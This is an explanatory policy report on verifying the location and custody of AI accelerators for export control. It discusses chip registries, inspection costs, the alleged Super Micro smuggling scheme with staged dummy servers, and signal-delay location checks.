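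That argument is mostly convincing for an entirely new factory. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. According to CSIS, China had only one plant with a working 7-nanometre production line in early 2025, and it used older machines. A factory also needs many skilled workers, any of whom might talk, and Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. An investor quoted by CSIS says even Huawei's secretive lithography laboratory in Shenzhen is visible in satellite images.

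But equipment is harder to track than buildings. Industry sources told CSIS that two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, had bought American tools after promising to use them only for older kinds of chip. The tools later went to SMIC's 7-nanometre plant. The American toolmaker Applied Materials also sent, or tried to send, equipment worth about $126 million to SMIC through South Korea, in 56 export violations between 2020 and 2022, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. The Commerce Department announced a penalty of about $252 million in February 2026, more than three years after the last violation. Aarne and Petrie propose registering chipmaking equipment as well as factories, with random inspections to check that each machine is where it should be.

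Knowing a factory's location also doesn't reveal how much it makes. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025, and rejected a reported figure of 200,000. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. The highest figure was about four times the lowest, even though the plants were well known. With that much uncertainty, inspectors would need to see the factory's records to detect an extra 5% of output.

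Aarne and Petrie warn that governments could make companies under their control falsify even those records. That is difficult with Nvidia's accelerators, because a false count of dies made in Taiwan would have to match the memory makers' sales records in South Korea and the United States. Huawei is trying to bring processor dies, memory and packaging under its own control in China. If it succeeds, one government could alter all the records an inspector would compare.

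## Checking an accelerator at each handover

Supporters of chip tracking can point to the defence industry, which already inspects parts, records their owners and certifies their makers. This precedent supports similar rules for accelerators only if four premises are true:

1. The defence methods detect false parts.
2. Accelerators pass through comparable handovers.
3. The cost is bearable.
4. The people who hold the chips want true answers.

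A smuggler doesn't want checks to give true answers, but checks could also fail in an entirely honest supply chain if they missed fakes, came at the wrong points or cost too much.

There is good evidence that tests can detect crude fakes, but only weak evidence that they can detect careful ones. An independent laboratory classed all 12 parts it tested for GAO as suspect, but a leading test for used chips flags about one new chip in six as used. Fake accelerators should be easier to detect, because a dummy can't do an H100's work. A smuggled H100, however, is genuine, so the defence rules on traceability are a closer model than the laboratory tests.

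Until delivery, accelerators change hands in much the same way as memory chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that some customers buy from Nvidia and others from server makers such as Dell. Still others buy from resellers, mostly small firms around the world that get their stock from a few large distributors. The similarity ends at delivery, because a data centre can later sell its accelerators, move them or rent them to someone abroad.

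### What makes accelerators easier to check

Few companies make accelerators. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each dual-use good on the international control list for nuclear exports has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

Accelerators are also still in production, so Nvidia can give inspectors golden samples and test programs. This advantage may fade as today's accelerators age and Nvidia loses interest in them.

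Nvidia can also issue new firmware for chips it has already sold. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using an update to add location checks, which they estimate would cost less than $1 million to develop. Attestation can verify an accelerator's identity remotely, but only while the accelerator is connected to a network, so it doesn't work on one crated in a warehouse.

### Test costs and chip prices

Most checks cost little compared with the price of an accelerator. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the price of an H100 at $25,000 and of an older A100 at $7,000. The table compares the H100 with a $50 memory chip.

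| Check | Cost | Share of a $50 memory chip's price | Share of a $25,000 H100's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA ink | About $358 per chip | 715% | 1.4% |
| Remote location check | $2.50 to $12.50 per chip a year | Not possible | 0.01% to 0.05% |
| Site inspection | About $30 per chip on site | 60% | 0.1% |
| Opening the package | The chip, plus the laboratory's fee | Over 100% | Over 100% |

The ink figure comes from Lee Mathiesen's estimate of $7,150 in extra costs for an order of 20 chips. For location checks, Avellar and Grunewald cite an annual cost of $2.5 million to $12.5 million for the servers that time the chips' responses. The table's figure is that cost divided by an assumed one million accelerators.

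The inspection figure is an illustration based on checking 260 of the 1,000 accelerators at a site, which gives a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy if ten are present. Each check takes half an hour at $150 an hour, and travel costs $10,000.

Destructive tests are the exception. Dissolving a sample of 22 memory chips wastes $1,100, but doing the same to 22 H100s would waste $550,000.

At $30 per chip, inspecting five million accelerators would cost $150 million, a third of the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for 2027 for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want exporters or accredited auditors to share the work, but no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet. The inspections seem affordable if sellers or owners pay for them, but probably not if the bureau pays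 for everything.

### What makes them harder to check

A broker's memory chips arrive loose, so a laboratory can look at every one, but an inspector has to shut down a server and open it to see the accelerators inside.

A large data centre can also hold tens of thousands of accelerators, whereas a depot might buy 200 memory chips at a time. An inspector looking for ten dummies among 10,000 units would need about 2,590 checks, which would take 32 working weeks at half an hour each. A remote identity check could cover the whole site far more quickly, so it makes sense to use physical inspections mainly to confirm that the remote check is reliable.

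Resale makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Under current US rules, Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for what happens after a distributor resells their chips, unless they knew that the buyer planned to divert them. They must investigate warning signs and can't deliberately avoid learning of such plans. US export law also binds foreign resellers, but American investigators may need another government's help to see their records.

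The scale of smuggling is uncertain. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. US officials reportedly put the total at more than 115,000.

### Proposals for a chip registry

The usual proposal for tracking chips through resale is a registry. Rahman credits a 2023 paper by Fist and Grunewald with proposing one for export controls that would require a report whenever someone holds, transfers or decommissions a chip. Later proposals combine some or all of four elements: an identifier added at manufacture, reported transfers, random audits and verified decommissioning.

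*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses an international registry to which chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report transfers. It leaves open how best to attach an identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. Belfield would start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. This would be quick to set up but would leave out the server makers and resellers through which smugglers have allegedly obtained chips.

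| Proposal | Who reports | How someone checks the reports | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | Chipmakers, sellers and resellers | Audits of the ledger | Show governments who has computing power |
| Belfield | Six companies at first | Random audits, from factories to data centres | Keep advanced chips from countries outside an agreement |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip owners and data-centre operators | Inspections of a random sample, with cameras if needed | Verify a treaty between rival states |
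| Avellar and Grunewald | Owners, and ideally foreign re-exporters | Requests to send in randomly chosen chips | Enforce US export controls |

Some of these purposes require a more complete registry than others. An export agency could catch smugglers with a registry that covered only half the chips in Southeast Asia, but a treaty that limits AI training could fail if one country had a large stock of unregistered chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a global registry for an especially demanding purpose, which is to help governments halt dangerous training runs.

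Belfield would make the last recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip. This gives sellers a strong reason to report sales promptly, since they would otherwise be blamed for what the buyer did. But a seller could escape responsibility by registering a sale to a shell company. To prevent that, the registry could keep the seller responsible until someone had verified the buyer and the buyer had confirmed receipt.

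Any registry would also start out incomplete. Scher and Thiergart note that millions of AI chips already exist and that, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would use purchase records to help find them, on the reasoning that even secret government projects probably bought chips through traceable channels. *OHGOOD, a coordination body for compute governance* recommends starting with a broad definition of an AI chip, because removing a chip from a registry is easier than tracing one that was left out.

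*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry that runs from fabrication to destruction with the accounts that countries keep of nuclear material. For a data centre, the calculation would be:

expected stock = opening stock + arrivals − departures − chips destroyed

Suppose a data centre starts the year with 10,000 accelerators, receives 2,000, sells 500 and scraps 45. It should have 11,455. If an auditor finds 11,400, then 55 are missing. A nuclear plant expects small discrepancies because it has to measure powders and liquids, but chips can be counted, so someone should be able to explain every missing one.

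### One accelerator from foundry to scrap

Suppose a registry exists and a data centre in Malaysia buys an H200 through a reseller. The checks could work like this:

| Stage | Check | Who performs it | Evidence it leaves | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry to packager | Compare the dies shipped with the dies received and the test logs | Both plants, with an outside auditor | Matching lists of die identifiers | Good dies that the foundry reports as failures |
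| Packager to server maker | Switch on the accelerator and compare its signed identity with its label and registry entry | Server maker | A signed response and a registered transfer | An unregistered accelerator sent to someone else |
| Server maker to reseller | Compare the serial numbers and tamper-evident seals with the packing list | Reseller | A signed receipt and photographs | A swap that leaves convincing labels and seals |
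| Reseller to data centre | Investigate the buyer, match the shipping papers and run attestation after installation | Reseller, then an auditor | Ownership records, delivery records and a signed response | A well-documented shell company, or a later move |
| Use in the data centre | Inspect or recall randomly chosen accelerators | Auditor or government | A dated report for each serial number | A move between checks, or use by a forbidden customer |
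| Data centre to scrapper | Confirm the chip's identity, then destroy the die | Accredited scrapper | A destruction certificate and a closed registry entry | A different dead chip with the right label |

The foundry and the packager may be the same company. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which proposes tracking every new AI chip from fabrication to installation, notes that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging these chips need. If a die passes from one TSMC plant to another, matching records from the two plants are weaker evidence than matching records from two separate companies. The memory makers' sales records would be a better outside check.

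Before the accelerator ships to the server maker, someone has to link its die, certificate and printed serial number in the registry. A mistake at this stage could go uncorrected for the rest of the accelerator's life. The server maker could catch many of these mistakes, since it has to switch on the accelerator anyway to test the finished server.

The server is hardest to check when it reaches the reseller. A small reseller may not have the power supply or cooling to run it, so it would probably have to rely on labels and seals, even though smugglers can move genuine labels to dummies. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that location checks wouldn't detect diversion in transit either. A registry could limit the problem by setting a deadline, such as 60 days after shipment, for the accelerator to respond from its declared address. Investigators could then look into shipments that missed the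 deadline, though a smuggler would have had two months to move the chips.

At the sale to the data centre, the reseller's paperwork should match the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving log. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low because companies can forge papers or hide their owners. A record from a separate source would help. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their imports of AI chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An auditor could compare those disclosures with the sellers' reports.

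Inspectors visiting the data centre should check the people they meet as well as the hardware. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. For the hardware, Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening quickly by serial number and confirming with attestation by a running chip.

While an accelerator is in use, the government could call it in for a check instead of sending an inspector. Avellar and Grunewald would give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If 10% of a large stock were missing, 22 requests would have about a 90% chance of including at least one missing chip. However, a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so 48 hours may be enough to bring a smuggled chip back.

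Honest owners could probably tolerate recalls. Staff at one American research centre already replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 A100s and H100s a year because of faults. The government could also lend the owner a replacement, although removing one accelerator might still interrupt the others in its server.

Scrapping is hard to verify because a dead chip can't respond to a challenge. An owner could put the serial number of a working accelerator on a dead one, send the dead one for destruction and sell the working one. At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a data centre with 10,000 accelerators would scrap about 45, and ten false write-offs on top of those could look like chance variation. The scrapper would need a second way to identify the die, such as a mark that the factory etched and photographed. The registry could also cancel the certificate of the chip reported as scrapped. The working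 chip would then fail any later identity check, but it would still run AI models.

### Privacy, secrecy and paperwork

A government could use a registry to find out who owns powerful computers and where they are. Sastry and colleagues ask how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse that information, and whether a registry could exempt small users. They point out that governments already monitor many large transactions. American businesses, for example, must report cash payments of more than $10,000.

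A 2025 proposal that Rahman discusses would register only clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, which would cost about $400,000 at the price he uses. Few individuals own that much hardware. But smugglers sometimes move only a handful of chips, so a better compromise might be to exempt small owners from reporting but require sellers to report every sale.

Companies worry that an order for 100,000 accelerators could reveal their plans to a competitor. Sastry and colleagues warn that records of companies' training compute would attract corporate and government spies, and that staff who left the regulator could take secrets to a rival. A chip registry would face the same risks. But exporters already file shipment details that several US agencies can read but don't publish, so a national registry would partly extend an existing practice.

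Governments would find an international registry harder to accept, because their rivals would want to read it. Each country could keep its own list and give the others only a cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the list. Inspectors could then ask to see randomly chosen entries. This would expose later changes to the list, but not a chip the country had left off from the start.

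In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which had also opposed DNA marking, called the chip-tracking requirements in a proposed US law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm his account.

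Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. *Report evaluating an AI chip registration policy*, written before the 2024 US election, described registration as immediately feasible but warned that the Bureau of Industry and Security might not have the money to enforce it.

The reports themselves should be manageable. Five million accelerators in servers of eight would fill 625,000 servers. If each server changed hands five times, the registry would receive about 3.1 million reports, a modest number for a database. If 0.5% of them contained errors that took two hours each to resolve, the corrections would take about 31,000 hours, or roughly 17 full-time staff for a year. The bureau could probably afford that, but it would still need sellers or outside auditors to do most of the site visits.

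## When the holder wants the check to fail

A repair depot that buys 80 memory chips from a broker is the victim if they are fake, so it wants the laboratory to test them accurately. The defence rules rely on this buyer to choose the sample, quarantine suspect parts and warn other buyers. A company that holds smuggled H200s has not been cheated, because its chips are genuine, and it could lose all of them if the check is accurate.

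### Who gains from a true answer

| Party | Counterfeit defence parts | Smuggled accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Original manufacturer | Loses sales and reputation to fakes, but gains little by helping to test old parts | Earns the same wherever the chip ends up, but risks fines and lost export licences |
| Dishonest reseller | Profits if the buyer doesn't test | Profits if nobody traces the chip after the sale |
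| Buyer | Has paid for a part that may fail | Has the chip it wanted, and may lose it if the check works |
| State | Is the final customer, and its own crews fly the aircraft | The exporting state wants the truth but also wants exports, and the state that receives the chip may be glad to have it |

A dishonest broker selling a counterfeit part has to deceive a buyer who can refuse to pay. Counterfeiters have adapted to known tests, but a suspicious buyer can always order another test. When an accelerator is smuggled, the reseller and the buyer cooperate, and between them they control the building, the paperwork and often the network connection that an inspector depends on.

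A check doesn't have to catch every smuggler, only enough to make smuggling unprofitable. If a smuggler gains G on each chip that gets through and loses L on each chip that inspectors catch, diversion stops paying once the chance of being caught, p, is higher than

p = G / (G + L)

If a holder gains $10,000 from each undetected diversion and loses $40,000 from each detected one (both figures are invented), the holder breaks even when the check catches 20% of diversions. But if the buyer on the export papers is a shell company with no assets, and its owners are out of reach, the loss may be close to zero. Even if the check caught nine diversions in ten, the holder would then lose almost nothing on those nine and still profit from the tenth.

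The exporting state can have mixed motives too. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating the data-centre company Megaspeed for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Commerce also approved the accelerator sales to Chinese buyers, though none of those chips had shipped by May 2026. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

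### Honest holders and reluctant victims

The contrast between the two settings isn't complete, because a company that falls victim to fakes has a reason to test its parts but not necessarily to tell anyone the results. Defence contractors often kept quiet about fakes because they feared lawsuits, and those under the federal accounting rules could have to pay for replacements themselves.

Most accelerator buyers are probably more like the repair depot than a smuggler. A company that spends $25,000 on a chip wants a warranty, firmware updates and technical support, all of which are easier to get if the manufacturer knows where the chip is. Customers had installed Nvidia's checking tool, Fleet Intelligence, on many of their GPUs before Nvidia announced that some customers would have to use it.

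Dishonest holders can also become easier to find if enough honest ones take part. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 data centres, 20 have diverted their chips and never respond to a location check. If the check is voluntary and only 30% of the honest sites sign up, 706 sites will be silent, and fewer than 3% of those will be smugglers. If the check is compulsory and 97% of the honest sites respond, about 49 sites will be silent, and roughly 40% of those will be smugglers. An agency could investigate 49 sites, which is a good reason to make the check compulsory even if no smuggler complies.

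### The Super Micro indictment

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The fullest official summary is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Its claims are allegations, and Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

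Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and they then went to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, and no one involved had a licence to send them to China.

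Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Prosecutors didn't say how many chips were involved, but prices from another smuggling case allow a rough estimate. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes an order for 232 servers worth $61.8 million, or about $266,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 9,400 servers, which would hold about 75,000 accelerators if each had eight. The true number may be lower, since servers with the newer B200 probably cost more.

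The defendants allegedly got past at least five kinds of checks. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes several that the Justice Department's announcement leaves out.

| Check | How the defendants allegedly defeated it |
|---|---|
| Documents naming the end user | They and Company-1's executives supplied false records |
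| Holds that Super Micro's compliance team put on shipments | Liaw and Chang took steps to have the holds removed |
| Proof that Company-1 had room for the servers | Chang helped to produce false data-centre leases |
| Super Micro's own audits | They arranged for a "friendly" auditor and staged thousands of dummy servers |
| A Commerce Department inspection in December 2025 | They staged some of the same dummies again, with new labels |

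The dummies were non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers. Super Micro's auditors were due to see them in August 2025 at a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. Prosecutors say Sun sent photos and videos of staged servers to one auditor, who was elsewhere "enjoying entertainment" that Company-1 had paid for (Scannell, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*).

Before the Commerce inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them and their boxes, and repacked everything. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* also reports an allegation that Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

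The compliance team's holds suggest it noticed something odd about Company-1's growing purchases. But senior people at the seller could allegedly overrule the team and influence who did the audit. Reading serial numbers more accurately wouldn't have fixed either problem.

### What gave the scheme away

Prosecutors know about the hair dryer because surveillance cameras filmed Sun and the other broker changing the labels. But the Justice Department didn't say in its announcement who owned the cameras, when investigators got the footage or what first made them suspicious. It is also unclear whether the Commerce officer was fooled at the December inspection. In a letter after the arrests, Super Micro (2026) said the scheme had deceived both federal authorities and its own compliance team, but the company had an interest in presenting the deception as hard to detect. The case is therefore good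 evidence of which checks smugglers think they can beat, but it provides almost no evidence of which check catches them.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro.

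Super Micro's independent directors ran their own investigation, which ended in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that they found no evidence that management had known of the alleged smuggling or that the company had sold restricted products to banned companies. The directors reviewed the transactions in the indictment and "a selection" of other customers. The second finding doesn't rule out smuggling, because smugglers usually buy through companies that aren't banned.

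In a separate case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that a defendant named English ordered servers for a buyer in Thailand in October 2023. In early 2024, the manufacturer of the chips for 600 of the servers couldn't verify the end user. CRN reports that the server maker put the order on hold and refunded a partial payment. It thinks the chip manufacturer was probably Nvidia.

That check may have worked because it came from a second company with no known link to the people arranging the sale. But in April 2024 English allegedly tried to order another 500 servers for a different Thai company, and signed a certificate naming that company as the end user. A seller who refuses one shell company needs a way to recognise the same people behind the next one.

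### Inspections without notice

The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly prepared the warehouse before the Commerce officer came, so they must have known a visit was likely. An unannounced visit would have given them much less time to prepare. Rehman argues that inspections of AI chips should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections can be, because a holder with enough warning can move the evidence.

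Random timing also suits this kind of fraud because diverted servers normally don't come back. Suppose inspectors visit each site at random, once a year on average. The chance of at least one visit within t years is

1 − e^(−t)

which is 63% after one year and 86% after two. A warehouse of dummies would have to pass whenever the inspectors came, whereas with fixed annual visits it would need to pass only on one known day.

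What inspectors do on arrival matters as much as the timing. They should choose the servers themselves, open them and run a few. If the warehouse doesn't have enough power to run them, inspectors could seal a random sample and take it to a nearby data centre. Each accelerator could then sign a challenge to prove its identity, which would also stop a holder from showing the same real servers at two warehouses under different labels.

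Electricity use is another clue, and an auditor can check it without relying on the holder. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 9,400 such servers in full use would need around 94 megawatts. The auditor could ask the local power company whether the site had ever used close to that much. This wouldn't expose a holder who claimed the servers were all still in storage, but the auditor should then ask why a company keeps buying expensive servers it doesn't switch on.

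American officials need permission from the host government or the owner to inspect a warehouse in another country, and asking for it warns the holder. A seller could require customers to accept unannounced visits as a condition of sale, and stop supplying those that refuse. That would give inspectors access to honest customers and put pressure on doubtful ones, but it wouldn't help with a shell company that had already received its last shipment.

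### What a signal delay can prove

A location check by signal delay relies on a limit that no holder can change, the speed of light. It works in three steps:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the accelerator a random number and starts a clock.
2. The accelerator signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.

The signal had to travel both ways in the time on the clock, so the accelerator can't be further away than

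d = c × t / 2

where d is the distance, t is the round-trip time and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Each millisecond therefore adds 150 kilometres to the greatest possible distance. Light in an optical fibre travels at only about two-thirds of that speed and cables rarely run straight, so the accelerator will usually be much closer. But an inspector who wants a firm limit should use the full speed of light, because a radio link can come close to it.

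Suppose the trusted server is in Singapore and the accelerator should be in Johor, just across the water.

| Where the accelerator really is | Approximate distance from Singapore | Fastest possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru | 25 km | 0.2 milliseconds |
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 2 milliseconds |
| Hainan, southern China | 1,900 km | 13 milliseconds |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 17 milliseconds |

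A response after 4 milliseconds would prove that the accelerator is within 600 kilometres. That rules out Hainan and Shenzhen, but not other buildings in Johor. It also rules out a dummy in Johor that forwards the challenge to a genuine accelerator in Shenzhen, because the round trip would take too long.

A slow response proves much less than a fast one, because a holder can delay a signal but can't speed it up. A response after 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, or from Johor over a congested network. So the server should try repeatedly and keep the fastest result. If only one attempt in five got through quickly, 20 independent attempts would give a 99% chance of at least one fast response.

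Geography limits the method too. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a trusted server there would need a response in less than a millisecond to be sure that the accelerator wasn't in China. Ordinary internet connections and the signing step could easily take longer than that. An agency can add servers closer to each data centre, but the time limit would still depend on how far each server is from the border.

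The measured delay also includes the time the accelerator takes to sign. If signing took 10 milliseconds, the server could not rule out that an accelerator in the same room was 1,500 kilometres away. The server could subtract the usual signing time, but then a holder who had extracted the key could sign on a faster machine and use the time saved to hide extra distance. Signing in 1 millisecond instead of 10 would hide up to 1,350 kilometres.

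A holder who extracted the key could also use a simpler trick and copy it to an ordinary computer in Johor, which would give quick, valid responses while the accelerator worked in China. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick response limits how far away the key can be, but that is evidence of the accelerator's location only if the key can't leave the chip.

A location check also doesn't work on accelerators that are switched off in boxes, as Company-1's supposedly were, and an accelerator in Johor will pass the check even if a Chinese company is renting it.

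### Nvidia's requirement

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, which estimates a chip's location partly from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia also plans to apply the new American rule on remote access to its chips worldwide, according to Diario Libre's *Nvidia refuerza el control sobre la ubicación de sus chips* (2026).

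Nvidia was under heavy pressure at the time. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to testify to Congress about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials suspected of working for China. Nvidia created a board committee on national security on 17 November, and then a chief compliance officer post that will report to both Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The officer's access to the board could matter if a senior executive tried to remove a hold on a shipment, as Liaw allegedly did at Super Micro.

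Nvidia can enforce its requirement by refusing to sell a neocloud any more chips, which the Commerce Department can't do, but Nvidia would lose the revenue from those sales. The tool's temperature and power readings also pass through servers the customer controls, so they are easier to fake than a signed response.

Coverage is the bigger gap. The requirement applies to neoclouds, so a company that buys servers as a supposed end user and leaves them in a warehouse may fall outside it. The tool also lacks cryptographic attestation for Hopper chips, which include two of the three models in the Super Micro indictment, the H100 and H200.

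### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department demand checks whether or not Nvidia wanted them. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for covered chips sent abroad or transferred within a foreign country. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be "periodic" audits at the customer's approved site.

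Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random. The distinction matters because the dummy servers in the Super Micro case were supposed to pass checks like a scheduled audit at the customer's premises. Commerce could still choose random visits under the same text, but the definition wouldn't require them.

Rehman also considers the deadline far too long. If the bill became law in December 2026, the requirement might not begin until December 2027. The original May 2025 version had shorter deadlines. Rehman assumes, without offering evidence, that industry pressure lengthened them.

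The chip industry objects that tracking may be infeasible. The committee's text partly addresses this by requiring reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible on the day the law takes effect. That wording protects companies from impossible demands, but it might also let them resist better methods developed later. The objection looks weaker for new chips, now that Nvidia is requiring some customers to run a location check, than for the H100s and H200s already in use.

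Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the annual defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own. In November lawmakers circulated revised language from the Chip Security Act and three other chip bills for the final text. Lau and colleagues report that the House's Republican speaker and its Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions.

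On 3 December, while the measures were still pending, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending in it.
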